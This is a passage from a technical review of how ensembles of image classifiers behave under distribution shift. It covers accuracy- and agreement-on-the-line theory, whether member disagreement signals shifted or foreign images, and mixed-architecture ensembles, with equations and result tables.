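Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive the accuracy line from the assumption that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply. The derivation holds unless the shift is large. On this account, the extra agreement makes a second model less useful but also makes accuracy predictable.

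Miller and colleagues offer a more concrete model. There are two classes, and the inputs of each are normally distributed around a mean, $+\mu$ for one and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

so the probit transform recovers the fraction in brackets. If a shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, that fraction changes by a factor of $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, which puts all of them on one line. Doubling the noise, for example, gives a slope of one half and takes every classifier with 95% accuracy to 79%. The means may also move in a random direction, because in high dimensions this hardly affects a classifier chosen without knowledge of it.

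The model requires the noise to keep its shape as it grows. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 with noise equally strong in all directions and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. This supports the model, but it still leaves out a lot. The model has only two classes, and its line always has zero bias, unlike the line for snow.

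Agreement is harder to explain because it also depends on how similar the two classifiers are. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) uses almost the same setting and measures similarity by the angle between the classifiers' weights, after adjusting for the covariance of the data. Even when accuracy lies perfectly on a line, agreement follows that line only for certain combinations of accuracy and similarity, and the range of these combinations is wider when the shift is small. Most pairs fall within the range when the data vary about equally in all directions, but when a few directions account for most of the variation, similarity differs greatly between pairs and many fall outside. Linear models can therefore produce matching lines too, contrary to the earlier impression that only neural networks can.

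The theories conflict on whether a tight agreement line guarantees a tight accuracy line. Baek and colleagues prove that, in their setting, pairs stray further from the agreement line as their members stray further from the accuracy line. But Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, found cases where only disagreement was linear. They studied networks that predict a number and have a fixed random first layer, and measured disagreement as the squared difference between predictions. In their theory, the lines for disagreement and error have the same slope but can have different intercepts. In their experiments on Camelyon17, disagreement followed a line, but error showed no clear linear trend.

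Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Agreement depends only on the inputs, so a change in which answers are correct can't affect it. A guarantee like the one Baek and colleagues prove therefore has to rest on an assumption about the labels, which an operator with only unlabelled data can't check.

### Shifts that break the lines

Newer benchmarks suggest that the original shifts favoured methods of this kind. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, including the agreement line, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as changes of location, background or population. This finding describes the ten methods as a group, so it doesn't show how badly agreement did compared with the others.

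Accuracy on shifted images still correlated with ordinary accuracy in *CNS-Bench* (2025), which uses generated images with a gradually increasing disturbance. Larger models did better on these images, but their higher ordinary accuracy explained the improvement.

A more basic criticism concerns which shifts researchers choose to test. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but misleads it elsewhere. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, most blond people in the training data are women, so a model that relies on this pattern may fail on blond men. The members of an ensemble may all learn the same misleading pattern. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show a line because they leave out harmful shifts of this type. Salaudeen, Zhang and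 colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that pooling unlike examples can also produce a line, hiding groups on which more accurate models don't do better. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, had already found real datasets on which the trend runs the other way.

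*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests a related problem, in which data come from several sources and the mix of labels from each source changes. Across five seeds, in-distribution accuracy on the worst-served group poorly predicted the same measure after the shift. The size of the shift predicted it much better, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97. Five runs are too few to rule out a linear relationship between the two accuracies over a wider range of models, but they resemble an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members may have almost the same accuracy before a shift and different accuracy after it.

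Some methods try to give an upper limit on error instead of a single estimate. They search for a model that agrees with the original on the old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search misses some of the possible disagreement, the limit will be lower and look more precise, but the true error may exceed it.

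## Whether disagreement says more than the members' own uncertainty

Two papers from 2022 used image classifiers to test whether disagreement reveals shifts that the members' own uncertainty does not. Abe and colleagues mainly studied shifts that keep the known classes, while Xia and Bouganis studied images from outside those classes. Both teams found that disagreement usually adds little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. The exceptions matter because they include images on which the members are individually confident and wrong.

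### Variance at a fixed level of member uncertainty

Abe and colleagues rely on the split of uncertainty by variance. For members $f_1, \dots, f_M$ with average $\bar f$, and with $U(f) = 1 - \sum_c f_c^2$, where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, it reads

$$\underbrace{U(\bar f)}_{\text{ensemble uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\sum_c \operatorname{Var}_m(f_{m,c})}_{\text{variance between members}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(f_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}.$$

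The equation follows from the rule that a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The test is whether shifted images produce more variance than ordinary images with the same average member uncertainty. The equation doesn't determine the answer, because the variance can differ even when the average uncertainty is the same. For example, five members that are each completely certain have an average uncertainty of zero, but the variance between them is zero if they all choose the same class and 0.8 if they choose five different ones.

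The experiment used ten deep ensembles for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. Each had five members and its own architecture. The architectures ranged from the older AlexNet and VGG-11 to wide and very deep networks. The shifted test sets were the re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, corrupted versions of both, and CINIC-10.

Variance was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found. Abe and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve that predicts variance from average member uncertainty, once for ordinary images and once for shifted ones. The two curves nearly coincided. The areas under the curves differed by about 1% in the paper's main examples, which were wide ResNets on CINIC-10 and AlexNets on the re-collected ImageNet. Measuring disagreement by mutual information instead of variance gave the same result.

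So the main change was in the mix of inputs. In an invented example, the variance is 0.01 when the members are fairly sure and 0.10 when they are unsure, on both ordinary and shifted data. If the members are unsure about 10% of ordinary images and 40% of shifted ones, the average variance more than doubles, from 0.019 to 0.046, even though the members disagree no more on shifted images at either level of uncertainty.

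To see how large a gap chance would produce, Abe and colleagues pooled the ordinary and shifted images, shuffled them into random groups 100 times and refitted the curves. Many of the real gaps were no larger than those from shuffling. Some corruptions were exceptions. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, for example, the variance of an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks rose well beyond what member uncertainty predicted. Abe and colleagues give these exceptions less weight because they were inconsistent across networks and corruptions, and the natural shifts gave more consistent results. But Fort and colleagues' direct evidence that members diverge under shift came from corrupted images, so the exceptions occur where the original claim was strongest. The area measure also combines all levels of uncertainty, so it could miss a difference limited to images that the members classify confidently.

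*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) supports the general pattern. It compares methods meant to separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. For most of them, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, and the estimates were also strongly correlated for a deep ensemble on ImageNet. Ranking images by disagreement therefore gives much the same order as ranking them by the members' own uncertainty.

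### Whether an explained rise still counts as growth

Abe and colleagues conclude that diversity isn't directly responsible for the higher uncertainty of ensembles on shifted data. In one sense this goes too far, because variance is part of the ensemble's uncertainty in their own equation, so a rise in variance raises the total. The members disagree more on shifted images, and an average or a vote can benefit from that whatever the cause. But the experiment shows that the members' own uncertainty largely predicts the rise in disagreement, so disagreement adds little information about whether an image has shifted.

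Controlling for the members' own uncertainty also has a weakness. The shift partly causes that uncertainty, so the control hides any effect the shift has on disagreement through uncertainty. Similarly, if an infection makes people feel worse partly by raising their temperature, comparing infected and uninfected people with the same temperature hides that part of the effect.

Calibration errors grow under shift, so an answer with a given confidence is more likely to be wrong on a shifted image than on an ordinary one. When the curves match, members with a given level of uncertainty disagree equally on both kinds of image, so their disagreement is little help in detecting the extra errors.

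In an appendix to the paper, Abe and colleagues show what additional disagreement could look like, using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that computes how uncertain a curve remains once some of its points are known. They drew 25 noisy points between 0 and 5 and examined the predictions from −5 to 5. The uncertainty from lack of data was much higher below zero, where there were no points, even when they compared places with the same amount of noise. Their ensembles showed no such gap, so they caution against treating the members as true samples from a Bayesian posterior, the range of models that remain plausible given the data.

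The Gaussian process example isn't fully comparable to a classifier. Its noise follows a fixed formula, $\sin^2 x + 0.01$, which takes the same values on both sides of zero however far away the data are. A classifier's own uncertainty does change as inputs move away from the data, so holding it fixed removes some of the effect that the test is meant to measure. The example is also a toy problem with one input dimension.

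Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, examined the Bayesian interpretation mathematically. (Cunningham and Pleiss also co-authored the 2022 paper, so this isn't an independent check.) They studied models that predict a number from $D$ fixed random features, training only the final layer on $N$ examples, with $D$ larger than $N$. If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance between members at an input $x$ is

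$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}.$$

Here $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty a matching Gaussian process would have at $x$, and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ measures the size of the function an infinitely wide model would learn. Only $r^2(x)$ depends on the input, so in this case the members disagree most at the inputs where the Gaussian process is least certain.

With more realistic features, the ensemble's variance no longer matches the Gaussian process's uncertainty. In an experiment with six training points and 200 features, the two had substantially different shapes. Dern and colleagues found that the variance still equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model trained on the same data. Disagreement then measures how much the prediction would change if the model were much larger, and that change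 may be small even where data are scarce.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information is a suitable measure of missing knowledge, and whether total uncertainty should be treated as the sum of two parts. If they are right, then when mutual information fails to rise, the measure may be partly at fault.

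### Ensembles against one larger network

Variance does have one exact and useful meaning. The Brier score of a prediction is its squared distance from the correct answer, so lower is better. If $B(f, y)$ is the score when the correct class is $y$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m B(f_m, y) - B(\bar f, y) = \sum_c \operatorname{Var}_m(f_{m,c}).$$

The variance is how much the ensemble's score improves on the members' average score. The score expands to $\sum_c f_c^2 - 2f_y + 1$. The last two terms are the same whether we average the members' predictions or their scores, so only the squares differ, and the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance. Abe and colleagues subtract the two scores in the opposite order in their main text, but their appendix has the correct sign.

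If two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the first class is correct, their scores are 0.02 and 1.62, with a mean of 0.82. The averaged prediction, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.50, an improvement of 0.32, which is also the variance. The improvement would be the same if the second class were correct. Variance therefore measures how much averaging helps, but not whether the answer is right.

A larger single network might improve the same predictions that an ensemble does. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed equally well, with both having a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on its re-collected version. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the re-collected images.

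Some of that correlation arises because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18 score, so either alternative can gain a lot on an image where that network did badly. Abe and colleagues' controls are more informative. They replaced the ensemble with another single network of similar performance, or the wider network with another ensemble, and found no significant difference in how similar the improvements were. They got the same result on CINIC-10 with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks. The evidence suggests that ensembling and enlarging a network help on much the same images, though with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76 the improvements can still differ on individual images.

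The comparison matches the models' performance but not their size. Dern and colleagues describe the wider network as four times as wide as one ResNet-18, which would give it roughly 16 times as many weights, or four times as many as the whole ensemble. In their own experiments, with random-feature models and small networks that predict numbers, ensembles and single models of the same total size had nearly the same error.

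### Ensembles have no extra robustness

Single classifiers tend to follow a line that relates their accuracy before and after a shift. An ensemble has effective robustness if it is more accurate on shifted data than this line predicts. Abe and colleagues compared hundreds of single networks and ensembles, and found that ensembles were more accurate than their members on shifted data but no more accurate than the line predicted.

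The evidence is strongest for the re-collected ImageNet. Separate straight-line fits for single networks and for ensembles each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in error on the shifted images. Their coefficients were nearly identical (0.105 and 0.101). On CINIC-10 the fits were looser, with $R^2$ values of 0.88 for single networks and 0.85 for ensembles. The coefficients were 0.029 and 0.039, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.002, so a modest difference is possible. The paper gives the same figures for the re-collected CIFAR-10 as for CINIC-10, presumably by mistake, so the plots are the only evidence for that dataset. These fits pool same-architecture ensembles with mixed ones, but separate plots show both kinds following the single-network trend.

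Under the heaviest corruptions, the results for single networks no longer fell close to a line, which made effective robustness harder to define. The results for ensembles and single networks still overlapped heavily.

The claim that ensembles have no special robustness is much better supported for accuracy than for calibration. On the re-collected CIFAR-10, ensembles had a somewhat lower expected calibration error under shift than their calibration on unshifted data would suggest. On the re-collected ImageNet, a linear fit accounted for only 11% of the variation in a related calibration measure, so there was no reliable baseline to compare ensembles with.

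This seems to conflict with the earlier control by Ovadia and colleagues, in which doubling a single network's filters brought no gain in accuracy or calibration at medium to high levels of corruption. But Ovadia and colleagues widened a network by a fixed amount, whereas Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary images, then tested whether it also matched the ensemble on shifted ones, using mostly natural shifts. A larger network can therefore match an ensemble, though added size doesn't guarantee it. Abe and colleagues note that training such a network isn't always straightforward, and still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance.

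### Disagreement as an alarm for foreign images

An ensemble can't correctly classify a foreign image, one that fits none of the classes it was trained on, so it can only flag it. Xia and Bouganis tested how well disagreement identifies such images, using five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 of ImageNet's classes. They used nine datasets of foreign images, including similar objects from other ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise.

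A detector gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold as foreign. Under the usual convention, the false-positive rate is the share of foreign images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so a lower rate is better. The table gives the average rate over all nine datasets and the rate for iNaturalist, the dataset of plants and animals.

| Score | False positives, mean of nine datasets | False positives, iNaturalist |
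|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Average entropy of the members | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Mutual information | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Energy of one network | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Average energy of the members | 43.4% | 40.1% |

Mutual information, the only score that measures disagreement alone, did far worse than the entropy of a single network. Averaging the entropies of five networks lowered the false-positive rate by 4.6 points. But adding the networks' disagreement to that average, which gives the entropy of their averaged prediction, raised the rate by half a point.

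The gap is narrower when measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. It was 83.5% for mutual information and 86.0% for single-network entropy. Disagreement therefore helps detect foreign images, but it misses many of them when the operator can tolerate few false alarms.

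Xia and Bouganis explain this by saying that mutual information, the measure of disagreement, is high only when members are confident in different classes, whereas most foreign images leave them unsure. Suppose that on a foreign image all five members spread their probability evenly over the same 50 classes. Each has a high entropy of 3.9 nats, but their mutual information is zero. If on a familiar image four members are certain of one class and the fifth is certain of another, their individual entropies are zero, but their mutual information is 0.50 nats. A detector that uses disagreement would flag the familiar image before the foreign one.

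Members can be uncertain and still disagree. With 200 classes, total entropy can't exceed 5.3 nats, and the mutual information of five members can't exceed $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats. The members could therefore have an average entropy of 3.7 nats and still reach the maximum mutual information, if each spread its probability evenly over a separate set of 40 classes. Low mutual information on foreign images suggests that the members tend to spread their probability over the same classes.

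At a given level of average entropy, mutual information was also about the same on familiar and foreign images. Abe and colleagues found the same for shifts that keep the classes. Textures were a partial exception. Their mutual information was slightly higher than that of familiar images with the same average entropy, and the entropy of the averaged prediction worked better on them than the members' average entropy.

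Ensembles nevertheless detected foreign images better than single networks did, and Xia and Bouganis offer another reason. Each member acts as its own detector, and the detectors make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. On this account, differences between members help because they make averaging more effective, not because disagreement is itself a warning. By the same reasoning, averaging should also improve a better score, and it did improve energy, which is computed from the network's raw class scores before they become probabilities. The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks, since the energy of one network beat every entropy-based score from five.

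### Where disagreement is the better alarm

Mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O, the only foreign dataset built from images on which a trained ResNet was confident. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such images also make the ensemble's members more confident, which lets them disagree more strongly. They point to a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement detected overconfident models that copied unfamiliar text instead of translating it.

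This exception matters to anyone who wants a second model as a safeguard. A network's low confidence is already a warning, but when the network is confidently wrong, other networks may provide the only warning. They can do so only if the networks' confident mistakes differ, and the results on ImageNet-O don't show that this holds for images selected in other ways.

Disagreement may also do better when many familiar inputs are ambiguous. An ordinary photograph of a desk with several objects on it can leave every member unsure which label to give. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that ImageNet photographs with several valid labels had much higher uncertainty than other familiar images. Common uncertainty scores separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Mutual information subtracts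 the members' individual uncertainty, so it should be less affected. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) makes this argument for noisy training data, though it notes that mutual information is promising but not the best choice on carefully curated datasets.

Some newer benchmarks compare only measures of disagreement, so they do not show whether disagreement works better than the members' own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that mutual information was the best of three such measures at detecting foreign data, with CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a set of food photographs as the familiar data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10 and warns that it may depend on the shift and the set-up.

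A direct comparison comes from Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. They fine-tuned four copies of a pretrained vision transformer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 and then showed them images from CIFAR-10. These are the results for one run:

| | CIFAR-100 (familiar) | CIFAR-10 (foreign) | Growth | AUROC |
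|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.451 | 1.247 | 2.8 times | 81.9% |
| Mutual information | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 times | 82.5% |
| Average member entropy (the difference) | 0.341 | 0.893 | 2.6 times | not reported |

Here mutual information grew somewhat faster than member uncertainty and detected foreign images about as well as total entropy, possibly because the members' predictions remained fairly confident. Their average entropy on foreign images was 0.89 nats, far below the maximum of 4.6 for 100 classes, which left plenty of room for members to confidently predict different classes.

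The amount of disagreement mattered little for detecting foreign images. Turkoglu and colleagues also built an ensemble that needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. Its mutual information, a measure of disagreement, was only 0.007 on familiar images and 0.026 on foreign ones, yet its AUROC was 82.7%. A detector only needs to rank foreign images above familiar ones, so nearly identical members can still give a usable signal, though they would be much less useful for correcting one another's mistakes.

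On familiar images, disagreement predicted errors less well than the ensemble's overall uncertainty did. When Turkoglu and colleagues discarded the fifth of CIFAR-100 test images that the four-copy ensemble was least sure about, it was right on 94.2% of the rest. When they instead discarded the fifth with the highest mutual information, a measure of disagreement, it was right on 92.4%. Many mistakes come from images that leave all the members unsure in the same way, and mutual information does not include that shared uncertainty.

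The size of the disagreement can also be a poor guide to how serious an error is. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a severity-grading task in which members disagreed slightly less on grade 3 cases mistaken for grade 0 (mutual information of 0.024) than on those mistaken for grade 2 (0.027), although the first mistake is more dangerous. Splitting the mutual information into a contribution from each class revealed a difference that was not visible in the total.

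Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels to give an image, not whether the image belongs to any of them. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates the two. More training data can make the problem worse, because it reduces uncertainty about the right model even though images from outside the known classes remain just as foreign.

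They demonstrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian approximation for its last layer. With more training data, the range of plausible models narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting foreign images, until it did little better than a single ordinary model. The experiment didn't use a deep ensemble, whose members start from different weights and may keep some differences however much data they see. But those members all learn from the same labels, so if a feature doesn't help separate the known classes, every member may fail to learn it, and they may all give a foreign image the same confident answer.

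## Combining different architectures, objectives and training data

People build mixed ensembles to avoid weaknesses that networks trained in the same way may share. This works well on ordinary ImageNet photographs if the members' training differs enough. There is less evidence on shifted images, and it is less favourable.

### From a new seed to a new dataset

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compares 82 image classifiers with a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It groups the classifiers by whether they differ from the ResNet-50 in random seed, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), architecture, training objective or training data. These categories overlap, because a new architecture usually needs new hyperparameters and a new dataset often comes with a new objective. The main comparisons include only networks with an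 ImageNet accuracy of 74–78%, so that a network doesn't look like a good ensemble partner just because it is more accurate.

They measure error inconsistency, the share of images on which exactly one of two networks is right. The joint failure rate is the two networks' average error rate minus half their error inconsistency. The last two columns of the table are for the ResNet-50 paired with the network in each category that has the highest error inconsistency with it.

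| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Networks | Error inconsistency | Both wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 8.5% | 19.6% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 19.1% | 77.0% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| Objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 17.7% | 78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 12.7% | 83.4% |

(The joint failure rates here follow from the paper's table of accuracies. Its appendix gives lower counts for three pairs, but they also fall as training differs more.)

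The best model to combine with the ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which learned from images and text collected from the web. ALIGN and the similar model CLIP are trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls the representations of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Such a model can classify a photograph "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing it with the names of the classes. ALIGN scored 75.5% zero-shot and the ResNet-50 scored about 76.5%, but together they reached 83.4%.

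Even these two networks' errors are far from independent. Both networks misclassify 12.7% of images, more than twice the 5.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.37, compared with 0.77 for two ResNet-50s that differ only in their seeds. ALIGN misclassifies 53% of the images that the ResNet-50 gets wrong, while a second ResNet-50 misclassifies 82% of them.

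It is hard to say which difference in training matters most. The objective category contains only two networks, and one vision transformer trained on ImageNet with ordinary labels differs from the ResNet-50 more than either of them does. Training on more data is not enough to produce a high error inconsistency. A transformer trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that includes ImageNet, had an error inconsistency of only 12.5%, about the same as many networks trained on ImageNet alone. The three networks with the highest values, ALIGN and two versions of CLIP, differ from the ResNet-50 in both training data and objective.

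Training on ImageNet's labels may also make networks' errors more similar. ALIGN's accuracy rose to 84.7% when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used those labels to fit a classifier to its features. Its error inconsistency with the ResNet-50 fell from 23.0% to 16.8%, which is partly to be expected from a more accurate network. But the correlation between the two networks' errors also rose, from about 0.37 to 0.49.

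### How specialization produces the gain

Error inconsistency only creates an opportunity. When one network is right and the other wrong, the average of their predictions follows whichever is sufficiently more confident. If $s$ is the error inconsistency and $c$ is the share of these contested images that the pair gets right, then

$$\text{pair's accuracy} - \text{members' mean accuracy} \approx \left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)s.$$

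A pair that is right on half of the contested images does no better than its members do on average. The published accuracies imply that $c$, the share of contested images the pair gets right, is about 63% for two ResNet-50s with different seeds and 83% for the ResNet-50 with ALIGN. Both figures are slightly too high, because the averaged prediction is occasionally right when both members are wrong. The gains over the members' average accuracy are therefore about $0.13 \times 8.5 = 1.1$ points and $0.33 \times 23.0 = 7.6$ points. ALIGN helps more because there are more contested images and the pair gets a larger share of them right.

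Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute the second effect to specialization. They compared the two networks' confidence on each contested image. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds were about equally confident, whichever was right. But CLIP was significantly more confident than the ResNet-50 on images that only CLIP got right, and the ResNet-50 was more confident on images that only it got right. CLIP did better on classes of human-made things, and the ResNet-50 did better on classes from nature. A network with a different architecture also specialized somewhat, but not in particular classes.

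The split between nature and human-made things explains only part of this. When the researchers gave each network more weight on its stronger classes, the pair correctly classified fewer than 15 additional images out of 50,000. Most of the useful information was already in the networks' confidence on each image.

The networks also seem to have learned different features. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the internal features of two networks, ranked them by how little they overlapped, and trained a simple classifier on the top-ranked ones. The classifier needed on average 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy when the networks differed only in their seeds, 1,392 when they differed in architecture, and 512 when they differed in training data.

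A weaker network can therefore be worth adding. Starting from a network with 82.9% accuracy, the researchers reached 86.7% by adding only networks that scored 77.4% or less on their own. But this doesn't work with every pair. Averaging the ResNet-50 with a network that scored 90.2% lowered the result to 89.0%, even though the two were trained very differently.

All of this evidence comes from ordinary ImageNet images. The paper has no results on corrupted or re-collected versions of ImageNet, and for shifted data its appendix only cites other work, including a dermatology study in which an ensemble with mixed objectives and datasets did better on unfamiliar conditions. Some of the gain may also disappear under shift, because the researchers had to calibrate every network with temperature scaling to get the best results from the ensembles, and Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration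 deteriorates when the data shift. If one network becomes confidently wrong, it can overrule another that is right. The pair could then have more contested images and still gain less from them.

### Randomly mixed ensembles on shifted images

Abe and colleagues tested mixed ensembles on shifted images. They grouped 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks by accuracy on ordinary images, then formed ensembles of four networks drawn at random from the same group. The shifted test sets included the re-collected ImageNet and CINIC-10. The mixed ensembles followed the same trend as single networks and same-architecture ensembles, so they had no effective robustness, meaning that they did no better on shifted images than their performance on ordinary images would predict.

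This is compatible with the large gain from adding ALIGN, because the two papers used different comparisons. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured how much a pair improves on its members, whereas Abe and colleagues measured whether an ensemble does better on shifted images than a single network that is equally accurate on ordinary ones. An ensemble can improve on its members and still do no better than that single network. On the line that Recht and colleagues found for the re-collected ImageNet, a network with 76.2% ordinary accuracy, like the ResNet-50, should score about 64%, and one with 83.4%, like the ResNet-50 and ALIGN together, about 72%. If the pair scored exactly what the line predicts, it would have no effective robustness, yet it would be eight points more accurate on the shifted images than a typical network with the ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy.

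Abe and colleagues also used different networks. They describe their pool as trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so it didn't include the combination of web data and a contrastive objective that produced the largest differences. Most of their ImageNet ensembles were probably similar to the pairs in the architecture row of the table above, which reached only 77.5% to 79.7%. The CIFAR-10 ensembles may have been even less varied. The 137 networks came from 32 architectures with two to five seeds each, and copies of one architecture tend to have similar accuracy, so a random draw from one accuracy group could easily include several copies of the same architecture.

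The results also depend on how the members are selected. Random draws show the average effect of mixing, while the result for ALIGN comes from the most different of 50 candidates. Someone building a backup system would choose the members deliberately, so random draws may understate what is possible. However, the best pair on ordinary images may not be the best after a shift.

The results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that mixing architectures trained on the same data raises accuracy but doesn't change how accuracy falls under shift. It is unclear whether adding a model like ALIGN would do more. If it did, this might be because ALIGN itself performs better on the shifted images, and using ALIGN alone could then give much of the benefit. Neither paper reports how often the members of a mixed ensemble fail together on shifted images.

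### Searching for members that work well together

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, found a larger benefit from mixing architectures under shift. They trained a pool of several hundred networks with different architectures, chosen either by random search or by an evolutionary search, which makes small changes to architectures that have already worked well together. They then built an ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most reduced the ensemble's loss on held-out images.

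The table gives the error rates of ten-member ensembles in one of their comparisons, with corruption at severity 5 out of 5.

| What varies between members | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.2% | 43.3% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Seed, learning rate and regularization | 8.1% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 67.2% |
| Depth and width | 8.0% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 67.9% |
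| Internal design, random search | 8.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 61.3% |
| Internal design, evolutionary search | 7.7% | 34.9% | 28.4% | 60.7% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the best mixed ensemble makes 6% fewer errors than the seed-only ensemble, and on corrupted images it makes 19% fewer. For CIFAR-100, the reductions are 1% and 11%. On both datasets, the benefit of mixing grows under shift, even when measured as a share of the seed-only ensemble's errors.

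Part of this benefit comes from how the researchers selected the members. For the corrupted tests, they chose members using held-out images with four types of corruption that didn't appear in the test. Every ensemble in the table except the seed-only one had this advantage. Selection alone can't explain the result, because varying only the depth and width, or the learning rate and regularization, helped much less. But a pool of varied designs also gives researchers more chances to find networks that individually withstand corruption.

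In a second set of designs, three-member ensembles were tested on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The error rate was 46.3% for copies of the design that did best on ordinary held-out images, 37.1% for copies of one design that the researchers chose using corrupted images, and 32.5% for a mixed ensemble. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without mixing. At severity 3, however, choosing one design using corrupted images didn't help. Its copies had an error rate of 28.3%, compared with 27.1% for copies of the design that did best on ordinary images and 22.0% for the mixed ensemble. Mixing itself seems to help, but how much varies a lot.

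It is less clear whether the members of the mixed ensembles disagreed more. Zaidi and colleagues measured disagreement divided by the average error rate. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this ratio was 0.95 for the mixed ensembles found by random search and between 0.82 and 0.95 for deep ensembles, depending on the design. A ratio of 0.95 means that two members still share at least half of their errors on average. Mixing also did not clearly help with inputs from no known class. The mixed ensembles were more uncertain than deep ensembles about random noise, but similarly uncertain about images of house numbers.

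In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture fixed and varied the regularization and the label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence. They trained networks with 100 random combinations, picked the networks that worked best together, retrained those from several seeds and picked again. With four small ResNets on CIFAR-100, this method gave a ratio of disagreement to error of 1.32 and an accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 1.18 and 72.6% for a deep ensemble.

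On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though, mean accuracy was similar for all the ensemble methods that Wenzel and colleagues tested. Ensembles whose members disagreed more on ordinary images had no clear advantage after the shift. Unlike Zaidi and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues don't describe using corrupted images to choose the members, which may be one reason the results differ. An operator can choose members this way only if they have some idea of the coming shift.

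### Vision models trained on different web data

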